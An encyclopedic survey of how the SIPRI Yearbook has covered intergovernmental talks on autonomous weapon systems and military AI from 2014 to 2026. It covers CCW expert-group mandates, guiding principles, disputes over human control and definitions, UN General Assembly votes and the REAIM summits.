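# Autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in the SIPRI Yearbook

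## What the SIPRI Yearbook is and what its entries on autonomous weapons contain

The SIPRI Yearbook is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) annual survey of armaments, disarmament and international security. Oxford University Press publishes it in print and online. Nearly every edition since 2014 has covered how governments are dealing with autonomous weapon systems (AWS). States have not agreed on a definition, but the term usually means weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so the entries mostly cover diplomacy. The entries first appeared under conventional arms control and are now part of a chapter on military and civilian artificial intelligence (AI).

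SIPRI, founded in 1966, describes itself in the summary booklet for the 2026 edition as an independent international institute that uses open sources to provide data, analysis and recommendations (SIPRI 2026). Relying on open sources limits research on autonomous weapons. Researchers can use conference papers and broadcast meetings to establish what a delegation said in Geneva, but they can learn much less from them about what the same country's armed forces are building. SIPRI also takes part in the debate, and on its research programme page, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, it says it has contributed to the intergovernmental discussion since that discussion began.

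The 2026 edition has 17 chapters in three parts: international security and armed conflict; military spending and armaments; and non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament. The AI chapter is Chapter 14, in the third part, between the chapters on conventional arms and cyber technologies.

Each edition is named for the year it is published and covers the previous calendar year. The 2026 edition, which SIPRI (2026) launched in June of that year, covers 2025. Editions sometimes include a fact from the first weeks of the new year, but coverage of the rest of 2026 has to wait for the 2027 edition.

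Much of the Yearbook becomes free after a delay. According to SIPRI's *Yearbook archives*, readers can download the editions of 1968 to 2000 as single files and those of 2001 to 2023 chapter by chapter. Newer editions require a print copy or a subscription, apart from some samples. For the 2025 edition, SIPRI (2025) offers the introduction and three chapters for free, including the one on AI. The 2026 AI chapter is also a free sample, and the 2024 entry is on SIPRI's website. The free summary booklets cannot replace the full chapters, since the one for 2026 reduces the 23 pages on AI to a single page.

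SIPRI warns that editions are not comparable from year to year, because it keeps extending its data sets further back in time and refining its methods. This matters a great deal for figures on military spending, but less for the entries on autonomous weapons, which contain no such data series.

### The law and the institutions

Most of the arguments in the entries concern three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. Applying all three requires judgement about a particular situation.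 A commander who activates an AWS may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, so must make that judgement in advance and in more general terms.

States agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapon systems (AWS) but disagree about whether it is enough. Boulanin's entry in the 2023 edition, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, groups the proposals that governments made in 2022 by their position on this question. Some governments held that existing law suffices and offered voluntary measures to help states comply with it, while others wanted new limits and requirements. IHL also covers only armed conflict, so police use of the same weapons falls under human rights law.

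The main forum for the dispute is the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW Convention), which restricts or bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2019), describe it as an umbrella treaty, a framework to which its parties add protocols on specific weapons. It had five protocols and 125 states parties at the end of 2018. A binding rule on AWS could therefore be a sixth protocol. Argentina and ten other states proposed a text called "Draft Protocol VI" in 2022.

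The parties decide by consensus, so a measure passes only if no party objects. This rule explains much of what the entries report. A chair drafts conclusions, delegations remove whatever any of them cannot accept, and the rest becomes the agreed report. If too little remains, the chair can issue a summary under his or her sole responsibility, as happened in 2021. A final report with little in it is poor evidence that the proposals lacked support, because a few states can block a text that most favour.

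The talks take place in a group of governmental experts (GGE). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online guide to the process, traces the group's origins to 2013, when the parties to the convention agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three informal meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties decided to set up a formal group. In *Moving forward in 2016*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants a ban, called that decision the most significant development of its year. The GGE first met in November 2017. Despite its name, it is open to all parties, to states outside the convention and to international and non-governmental organizations. It cannot adopt a treaty, but reports to the annual meeting of the parties or to a review conference, normally held every five years. These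 bodies decide whether its work continues and on what terms.

The GGE's mandate refers to *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Boulanin prefers AWS, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and with what effect, and that such weapons can injure people or damage property without killing anyone. In the entries, LAWS appears in the official names of the group and of UN resolutions, while AWS is more common in the analysis.

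Since 2023 the United Nations General Assembly in New York has been a second forum for discussing AWS. A resolution goes through two votes there. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on a draft in the autumn. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes some weeks later, and only this second vote makes the draft a General Assembly resolution. Every UN member has a seat in both bodies, but the totals often differ because governments can miss one of the votes or change their position between them.

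Readers comparing editions need to check which vote an entry reports. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* (Boulanin, 2024) gives the First Committee's vote of 1 November 2023 as 164 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the plenary vote of December 2025 as 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. Because the votes come from different stages of the procedure, the matching figures of 164 do not show that support was level.

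A few opponents cannot block a text in the Assembly, because it can decide by a two-thirds majority. Its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but it can use them to commission reports from the secretary-general and convene meetings. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York the following May.

### How an entry is built

Most entries follow much the same order. The author begins with the underlying policy question, whether autonomous weapons call for new regulation, and briefly describes how far states moved on it during the year. The author then describes the GGE's mandate and calendar. In the 2026 edition, for instance, Bruun and colleagues quote the instruction to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They explain that the last four words leave open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and record that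 the group met for five days in March and five in September 2025.

The longest part of an entry sets out positions by topic. The topics change little from year to year: what counts as an AWS, what IHL requires, how much control humans must keep, who is accountable, and what form any new rules should take. Authors name states on each side, but usually as examples. On whether to keep the word "lethal", Bruun and colleagues name China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the few that insisted on it, and describe the other side only as "most states". Readers can therefore seldom tell from an entry alone where every government stood. The 2023 edition is more helpful than most because Boulanin included a table of ten written proposals with their sponsors.

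The entries then describe the outcome. The more detailed ones compare the chair's draft with the text that states finally adopted, so the reader can see what was removed in the search for consensus. The author then gives a short, generally cautious judgement on prospects. In *Humanitarian arms control*, in the 2015 edition, Boulanin and Grip thought that states were unlikely to reach any substantive agreement on LAWS that year. Eleven editions later, Bruun and colleagues called 2026 "a defining year" and declined to predict whether the GGE would reach consensus.

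Boulanin's eight pages in the 2023 edition have 26 footnotes, and the 2026 chapter has 94. Most cite UN documents, whose symbols follow a pattern. For example, CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.8 is the eighth working paper of the GGE's 2022 session, and A/RES/80/57 is resolution 57 of the General Assembly's 80th session. CRP stands for conference room paper, which chairs often use to circulate drafts. Where no document records what a delegation said, authors cite the UN's video recordings, sometimes to the minute, and occasionally interviews with diplomats.

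They also rely on the *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The newsletter's reports from the conference room are detailed, but the organization behind them has a declared position. In the 2023 edition, Boulanin cites one of these reports as the source for the important finding that most states could accept a two-tiered approach, which would prohibit some AWS and place limits on all others.

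The first entry, *The governance of autonomous weapons* (2014), differs somewhat from this model. It was written before the expert meetings had started, and the campaign's web page for the entry describes it as an overview of the technology and the emerging debate.

### The entries from 2014 to 2026

Twelve editions contain an entry on autonomous weapons. SIPRI's own lists of earlier coverage, including those in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions, skip from 2014 to 2017. They omit the 2015 edition, in which Boulanin and Grip wrote seven pages on the first informal meeting of experts. Later authors may have overlooked that section because it has a general title and also covers cluster munitions, although Boulanin compiled two of the lists himself. Because the lists miss the 2015 section, the absence of 2016 is only weak evidence that the 2016 edition does not cover the subject.

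| Edition | Authors | Title of the section or chapter | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Anthony and Holland | The governance of autonomous weapons | 423–31 | 9 |
| 2015 | Boulanin and Grip | Humanitarian arms control (part on LAWS) | 589–95 | 7 |
| 2017 | Davis and colleagues | Humanitarian arms control regimes (part on LAWS) | 559–61 | 3 |
| 2018 | Davis and Verbruggen | The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 383–86 | 4 |
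| 2019 | Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen | The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems | 452–57 | 6 |
| 2020 | Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin | The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems | 502–12 | 11 |
| 2021 | Bruun | The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems | 518–24 | 7 |
| 2022 | Bruun | Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems | 532–44 | 13 |
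| 2023 | Boulanin | Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems | 463–70 | 8 |
| 2024 | Boulanin | Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security | 525–39 | 15 |
| 2025 | Palayer and Bruun | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security | 329–46 | 18 |
| 2026 | Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security | 437–59 | 23 |

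The table's page range for 2019, 452–57, comes from SIPRI's list in the 2020 edition. The whole section begins on page 449, and in later lists its range is 449–61 or 449–57. The range for 2025 runs up to the start of the next chapter, which is on page 347 according to the contents list of SIPRI (2025).

Vincent Boulanin or Laura Bruun wrote or co-wrote every entry from 2019 onwards, and they co-wrote the 2026 entry. The entries are therefore consistent in method and vocabulary. But when two entries agree, one does not independently confirm the other, particularly on judgements about which states were obstructive or how close states came to agreement.

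Coverage grew from 3 pages in the 2017 edition to 23 in the 2026 edition, but most of the added pages cover other uses of AI. Autonomous weapons take up about six and a half pages of the 2026 chapter. The longest entry on autonomous weapons alone, by Bruun in 2022, was 13 pages.

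## Editions of 2014 to 2023: autonomous weapons as a question of conventional arms control

Ian Anthony and Chris Holland wrote the first entry, in the 2014 edition, for a chapter on conventional arms control. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and military confidence building*, the public summary of that chapter, uses the term "fully autonomous weapons" and leaves open whether states should regulate them and, if so, how. States had discussed the matter during 2013 in the CCW and the UN Human Rights Council.

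The summary deals with diplomacy and does not describe the technology. Its list of newer forms of restraint, existing or under discussion, includes a shared ethical code on the possible misuse of AI and robotics. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a web page on SIPRI's section that quotes its conclusion on the need to ensure that the "legal framework also develops adequately in response", and adds that this includes a response to the calls for a moratorium or a ban. The quotation does not specify what the law should contain, and even the campaign does not present it as support for a ban.

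In the 2015 edition, which covers 2014, Boulanin and Grip report that Austria proposed a moratorium at the first informal meeting of experts in May 2014. It asked states to freeze existing programmes to develop LAWS and not to start new ones. Spain thought this premature until states had jointly defined what a moratorium would cover. France opposed it because civilian research uses the same technologies. Israel and the United States did not comment. The argument over the word "lethal" also began at this meeting. France found the word useful for separating human from non-human targets, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised much the same objection to it as Boulanin did later. That November, most delegations that spoke wanted to discuss the subject in more depth, but Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic".

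### From informal talks to a formal group

The 2017 edition, which covers 2016, treated autonomous weapons as one item in a survey of humanitarian arms control, which puts the protection of people ahead of the security of states. The parties decided to create the GGE at the convention's Fifth Review Conference of 12–16 December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on their next annual meeting. They asked the group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, in the 2020 edition, that states deliberately left this mandate broad. After three years of informal talks, the states still had very different views of what the problem was.

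Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, in the 2018 edition, cites the 2017 edition for the subjects that the new group was to examine. The list began with the characteristics of LAWS, a working definition and the application of international law, particularly IHL. The remaining subjects were human rights law, accountability, ethics, regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations.

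The group had ten days of meetings planned for 2017 but met only for a week in November, because the convention had run short of money. Some parties had not paid their contributions, and UN financial rules required all the funds for a meeting in advance. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, steered the November session away from definitions, on which earlier talks had failed, and towards panels on technology, military use, and law and ethics. Davis and Verbruggen report that states and experts widely agreed that humans must keep some form of control over weapons, especially over the selection and engagement of targets. They did not agree on what "meaningful human control", a common phrase for this requirement, would involve. All states accepted that IHL applied to LAWS, but some doubted that human rights law did.

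Many delegations still wanted a working definition, but they failed to agree on one because they disagreed about its scope, including whether it should cover weapons already in service, defensive systems and semi-autonomous ones. They were also divided on policy. By the campaign's count, 22 states favoured a ban. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, proposed a legally binding instrument to regulate LAWS, and France and Germany suggested a political declaration. A few states, notably Russia and the United States, thought it too early to work towards any concrete outcome. Davis and Verbruggen's outlook did not go beyond the group's plan to meet for ten days in 2018 and concentrate on the characteristics of the weapons and on human–machine interaction.

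LAWS fit awkwardly in that chapter. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control* (2018), the chapter overview, is mostly about weapons that were already causing casualties, such as landmines and cluster munitions. It cites at least 15 399 civilians reported killed by explosive weapons in the first 11 months of 2017. Nobody could produce a comparable figure for LAWS because states did not agree on whether such weapons existed yet.

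In the 2019 edition, on 2018, LAWS entered the title of the section, which still covered incendiary weapons, mines and explosive weapons in populated areas as well. Boulanin and colleagues give most attention to what human control might mean in practice. Gill had summarized earlier discussions in a diagram, the "sunrise chart", with four points at which people could exercise control:

- during research and development;
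- before deployment, through testing, evaluation and certification;
- at deployment, when someone activates the weapon;
- during operation, when someone may be able to supervise or stop it.

Some states wanted to add political direction before development and an assessment after use. The chart made agreement easier because a government that rejected constant supervision could still point to testing or the decision to activate the weapon as human control. Because it accommodated such different positions, the chart settled little. States agreed that humans should retain control, but not on the type or degree of control, or on whether existing law already required it or new law was needed.

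Gill also asked states to weigh four policy options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, practical measures to apply existing law better, and no further action. The practical measures mainly concerned Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States leaned towards no action. By then 28 states supported a binding instrument, and China had become the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to favour a ban. But China's proposal was much narrower than the campaign's. It would have banned use but not development or production, and covered only weapons with all five of its listed characteristics, one of which was that nobody could stop an attack after activation.

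None of the four options won consensus, but the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" after two days of negotiations that much shortened the chair's draft report. The group recommended another ten days of meetings for 2019, and some states wanted twenty. The parties settled on seven at Russia's insistence.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The 2020 edition, which covers 2019, gave autonomous weapons their own section for the first time since 2014 and named it after the GGE. SIPRI also retitled the chapter *Conventional arms control and new weapon technologies* (2020). The group's main result in 2019 was a set of 11 guiding principles, which the parties to the convention adopted that November. Ten of them came from the 2018 list but were no longer described as "possible".

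Principle (a) is that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS. Principle (b) requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command. Principle (e) restates the duty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.

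Principle (c), the new one, was that human–machine interaction, at whatever stage and in whatever form, should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. How much interaction this takes depends on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The principle therefore specifies a result but no minimum level of interaction. It does not require that a person approve each target or be able to call off an attack.

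Under the remaining principles, states should guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and assess and reduce risks during design and testing. They should consider how the technology might help to uphold IHL, an idea that Russia and the United States in particular had put forward. They should not anthropomorphize the technology or hamper its peaceful uses. Principle (k) describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue that seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. The group affirmed all 11 principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

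Richard Moyes, of the non-governmental organization Article 36, a member of the campaign, argued that principle (a) adds nothing, since everyone can take for granted that IHL governs weapons in armed conflict (Moyes 2019). He also thought it misleading, because it seems complete but omits the limits on where and when IHL applies, and so helps to keep human rights law out of the discussion. Later entries support this to some extent. States agreed each year that IHL applied without settling what it required, and in 2021 they could not agree to include human rights law in their recommendations. But the principles also gave later chairs an agreed text to build on, which the group had not had before.

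There was less agreement on the phrase "human control". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that most states used it, but that Australia and the United States objected that "control" could mean different, even contradictory, things. The United States preferred "human judgement"; its defence policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The group's earlier reports had used "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, but at US insistence the group removed it from the 2019 report and made "human–machine interaction" the general term. Brazil, Costa Rica and others criticized the change. Russia caused more frustration at a late-night session in August by repeatedly asserting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, because many existing weapons have it.

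The parties also argued at length about the group's mandate and meeting time for the next two years. They widened the mandate, over Russian objections, so that the group could work on the "development" of the rules as well as their clarification. Almost all states wanted 30 days of meetings over 2020 and 2021, but Russia alone insisted on 20. They compromised on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The chair aimed for consensus recommendations in time for the 2021 Review Conference. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin noted that the campaign and several delegations might otherwise take the issue elsewhere, perhaps to a separate process like the one that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. They thought a state would need to lead and pay for such a process, and could not see which state would do so.

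### The pandemic and the 2021 Review Conference

The 2021 edition covers 2020, which delegations spent largely on procedure. Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which has the same title as the previous entry, describes the dispute over how to meet during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most states, including France and the United States, were willing to accept online or hybrid meetings. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, pointing to time differences and unequal access to technology. The group eventually held a five-day hybrid session in September, without Russia. A second session in November did not take place.

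Written work partly filled the gap. Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who chaired the group for the first part of the year, invited states to explain how they understood the guiding principles, received 23 papers and drew six points of agreement from them. One was only that states still had to work out the type and extent of human control that the law requires. Delegations got a little further in September, when they agreed that human control is a means of complying with IHL and not an end in itself, that it depends heavily on context, and that it is a process extending over the life of a weapon. Bruun cautioned against assuming that Russia, which had not attended, shared the apparent will to move forward.

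States continued to disagree over benefits and risks. Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States, all of which were developing autonomous weapons according to Bruun, expected the weapons to reduce human error and to operate in places too dangerous for people. Pakistan argued that a state would go to war more readily if it did not have to fear losing its own soldiers. Bruun was pessimistic, writing that some states, Russia in particular, might have exploited the pandemic to halt the process, and that it was uncertain what the group could achieve beyond the 11 principles.

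In the 2022 edition, which covers 2021, the section's title became "Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems". Bruun dropped "lethal" to reflect an emerging consensus, although India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word in the GGE's own work. The new title was broader than the contents, which were still almost entirely about the GGE.

The group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the Review Conference. The chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, took up a French and German idea to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that rules could be based on levels of autonomy. A two-tier approach based on how the weapons are used had more support. It would prohibit those that could not be used in compliance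 with IHL.

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended legally binding rules and proposed that AWS should attack only objects that are military by nature, never people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether these limits were legally feasible. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that IHL requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could improve compliance.

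Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration and a mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching and wanted to stay with past consensus, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that merely repeating the principles would ignore the progress since 2019. Russia opposed the whole plan and asked simply to renew the 2019 mandate.

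The group's last meeting, in December 2021, produced a few paragraphs and no recommendation on a mandate. Informal consultations kept the process going, and the Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It allotted 10 days for 2022, although most delegations would have preferred 15 or 20. Bruun thought that reaching any agreement was something of an achievement. A year later, Boulanin judged that the new mandate mainly renewed the old one. The chapter overview, *Conventional arms control and regulation of new weapon technologies* (2022), describes the mandate as "less ambitious". Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said jointly that those who use a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom". Bruun expected that supporters of a treaty might now look outside the convention.

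### The two-tiered approach in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks before the GGE's first session of 2022, and the 2023 edition's entry, by Boulanin, begins with the effect on the talks. On the first day, 7 March, most delegations condemned the invasion. Russia called for a postponement, arguing among other things that sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, turned the five-day session into an informal meeting, without the usual rules of procedure. Delegations could then discuss the written proposals, while Russia stayed mostly silent. At the formal session in July, Russia, sometimes supported by Cuba and India, took up much of the time with procedural objections, many about civil society's participation.

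Even so, Boulanin saw the gap between positions narrowing. China's paper and one by Finland, France, Germany and four other European states supported a two-tiered approach without explicitly demanding a treaty. The United States and others that had proposed only voluntary good practices said these were not necessarily incompatible with that approach.

This agreement covered the structure of possible rules much more than their content. Every proposal treated an AWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL as already prohibited, so a first tier limited to such weapons would mostly restate the law. Some states wanted just that, while others wanted to go beyond IHL for ethical and human rights reasons. Argentina and Palestine, like the ICRC, would have banned AWS that target people, and Chile and Mexico wanted rules that allowed for constant human supervision. States also disagreed about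 legal form. The head of the US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function", meaning that the group should first agree on the limits it needed and then decide whether to make them binding. Supporters of a treaty answered that developing binding rules of IHL was one of the convention's purposes.

Damico's first draft report included possible limits on design and use, an explanation of the human involvement that IHL requires, and language on state responsibility. Most of this was cut during the negotiations. The only remaining recommendation was that the group should "intensify" its consideration of the proposals in 2023.

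Boulanin ended by discussing where the talks should take place. The campaign, Chile and Mexico believed that the CCW process had reached a dead end, while France, India and the United States still considered it the most appropriate forum. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on new military technologies, and Austria delivered a statement on AWS to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The United States joined that statement despite its earlier opposition to new binding rules. The signatories did not intend to start a separate process, but Boulanin took their number and range as a sign that such a process had become more feasible. The GGE agreed on a text in May 2023, in the period covered by the next edition.

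### Cyber, space and missile technology

Autonomous weapons shared these chapters with a changing set of other technologies. The 2014 chapter had a section on cyber confidence-building measures, by which states try to prevent others from mistaking suspicious online activity for an attack. The 2019 chapter also had a cyber section, on arms control. The 2020 chapter had a section on outer space instead and covered cyber norms in its overview, while the 2021 and 2022 chapters had a section on each. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and regulation of new weapon technologies* (2021) explains that these subjects were linked by the lack of a specific treaty covering them. For LAWS, states could consider extending an existing regime, whereas for cyberspace and outer space they were still debating what kind of approach to take. The overview of the 2023 chapter, SIPRI's *Conventional arms control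 and regulation of new weapon technologies* (2023), lists no section on cyberspace or outer space, but it lists one on the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states notify each other before launching ballistic missiles and space rockets. SIPRI treated the code as a confidence-building measure and noted that its focus was falling behind developments in missile technology. None of these chapters had a separate section on AI.

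## Editions of 2024 to 2026: from autonomous weapons to military and civilian AI

The 2024 edition, which covers 2023, moved autonomous weapons from conventional arms control to a new chapter. The chapter's overview, SIPRI's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* (2024), describes the three subjects in its title as priorities in the effort to agree on responsible uses of new technology. AI had its own chapter in the 2025 edition. By the 2026 edition, cyber technologies and space security each had one too, according to the contents list in SIPRI's summary booklet.

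Boulanin, who wrote the 2024 entry, traces the change to events in 2023. For a decade, diplomats had discussed AI as a security problem almost exclusively in terms of AWS, and the CCW Convention had a "monopoly" on those talks. In 2023, Austria and other states put AWS on the UN General Assembly's agenda, while Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Philippines held regional conferences. Governments also began to discuss other kinds of AI. The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July, and two series of summits began, REAIM on military AI and the AI Safety Summits on advanced civilian AI.

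"Monopoly" slightly overstates the earlier position, since the Human Rights Council had discussed autonomous weapons as early as 2013. In 2023, by contrast, a body able to decide by majority took them up as a formal item. Boulanin calls the CCW a potential "single point of failure", meaning a part whose failure stops the whole system. France, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the Assembly's resolution only on condition that it named the GGE as the main forum. Boulanin interprets their support as an admission that too much was at stake to rely on the CCW alone.

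### The draft and final text of May 2023

The GGE's work that spring had disappointed the states that wanted a treaty. Damico, who still chaired the group, brought an ambitious draft report to the May session. Boulanin compares that draft with the text the group adopted.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| What an AWS is | A system that, once activated, can "identify, select, track and apply force to targets" without further intervention | No agreed characterization |
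| Which AWS are off limits | Those whose effects in attacks users cannot anticipate and control, as IHL requires | Those "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" |
| Human involvement | Those responsible must be able, where feasible, to "interrupt, disable or otherwise control" the system | "Control" is needed to uphold compliance with international law |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, design that makes it possible to attribute responsibility, training, and ways to report and investigate incidents | Training only |
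| Unintended engagements | Systems predictable and reliable enough for users to understand the likely consequences | Nothing |

Under the chair's test for a prohibited weapon, governments would have had to ask whether they could foresee and limit the weapon's effects in an attack. The adopted version rules out the use of any weapon that nobody could use lawfully, which Boulanin describes as "rather tautological". Austria, Cuba and Ecuador had wanted a stricter test than the chair's that would also rule out weapons that were not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States objected that these terms do not appear in IHL, and Russia proposed deleting the sentence.

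The objection about IHL also weakened the proposed limits on other AWS. The United Kingdom and the United States had both adopted principles for their own military use of AI, and the American ones include reliability and traceability. Yet both countries were among the strongest opponents of including such principles in the GGE's report, because IHL does not contain them. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to continue codifying IHL. The British and American delegations also argued that IHL does not require anyone to be able to interrupt an attack, and that such a rule would hold AWS to a higher standard than other weapons. The other states had to drop "human" from "human control" to keep any reference to control, which Austria regretted. Russia thought that accountability and risk reduction were matters for each state, and India opposed a mechanism to investigate incidents.

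Boulanin still concluded that the text reflected the spirit of the two-tiered approach and could form the basis of future regulation. That is a reasonable judgement of the text's structure, but neither tier contained much that governments had not already accepted. The argument that a proposal must already have a basis in IHL also sets a standard that is very hard to meet in a group that is supposed to consider new rules. If the group applied that standard consistently, it could only restate existing law.

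### The rolling text

The next chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, took a different approach in 2024 by introducing a "rolling text", a draft of the elements of a possible instrument that he revised as the discussions went on. The group did not have to adopt a final report until 2026. In the 2025 edition, which covers 2024, Palayer and Bruun describe the talks as constructive but say this was largely because no report was due that year.

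During 2024 states returned to the test they had cut in May 2023. Most, with Russia a notable exception, agreed that IHL already prohibits LAWS whose effects and behaviour users cannot reasonably anticipate or control. They disagreed about whether users must also be able to explain a weapon's actions and trace them to the people responsible. Austria, Mexico, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC thought so. The United States warned against confusing compliance with the practices that help to achieve it. Pakistan replied that these requirements do have a basis in IHL but that states had never had to think about them before.

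New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC also argued that LAWS should be used only where there are no civilians and only against objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits, arguing that compliance depends on the circumstances.

The group spent much of its time in 2025 on three expressions in the rolling text. In the 2026 edition, Bruun and colleagues report a possible way to resolve the old dispute over "lethal". The ICRC suggested keeping the word but adding that a system without lethal effects could still count as LAWS. The proposal had widespread support, including initial support from Israel and the United States, two of the states that had insisted on "lethal".

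The argument over the word "identify" was about how many functions a weapon must perform by itself to count as an AWS. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the characterization to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They argued that a weapon must identify a target before it can select one, and that leaving the word out might extend the characterization to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom considered identification part of selection and feared that a separate requirement would exclude too many weapons. Bruun and colleagues think that these apparently technical disagreements reflect governments' interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

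The third expression was "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The chair had combined the two rival terms, "control" and "judgment", and left the degree of human involvement to depend on the situation. Most states endorsed the phrase but disagreed on its legal meaning. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that IHL already implicitly requires such control and judgment. The United States saw them as useful guidance on how to comply, not as an existing duty. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would apply at every stage, from design to use. Wide support for the phrase is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a government could accept it without accepting any new obligation.

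In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. France, Germany, Nigeria and Pakistan were among them, but China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were not. The statement left open whether the instrument should be legally binding, which probably made it easier for such different governments to sign. Other states still considered existing law sufficient and wanted the group to continue clarifying how it applied.

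### REAIM and other military uses of AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023 to discuss the full range of military AI, including logistics, personnel management, and command and control. Some 2500 people attended, compared with about 200 at a typical GGE meeting. Of the 80 governments present, 57 endorsed a "call for action", whose main element was a plan for a global commission of experts.

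Boulanin attended the summit and reports three criticisms of it. Some participants, mainly from civil society, thought it focused too much on military benefits, objected to arms companies displaying their products, and noted that the call for action avoided AWS. Some government representatives complained that a small, mainly Western group had drafted the call and circulated it very late. The organizers also listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, as Brazil, India and South Africa did. Several observers found the call weak because it did not go beyond the guiding principles of 2019. Because of the opt-out rule, the 57 endorsers may include governments that simply did not respond.

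South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. According to Palayer and Bruun, 63 countries adopted its "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding list of 20 actions. China, India and Israel took part but did not adopt it, and the organizers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The blueprint covers AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations, and states that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

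It also covers decision support systems, which help armed forces to choose targets, plan operations or analyse intelligence. These are not generally considered AWS because a person still decides whether to attack. But if a system proposes targets faster than people can check them, their approval may provide little control. Palayer and Bruun consider the issue pressing because of reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine, and cite a report in *The Guardian* that Israel used AI to identify 37 000 Hamas targets. Their chapter is about diplomacy and does not assess these reports or explain how the systems work.

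The United States promoted a separate political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. To win their support, the United States had dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that some governments saw as legitimizing nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI other than LAWS.

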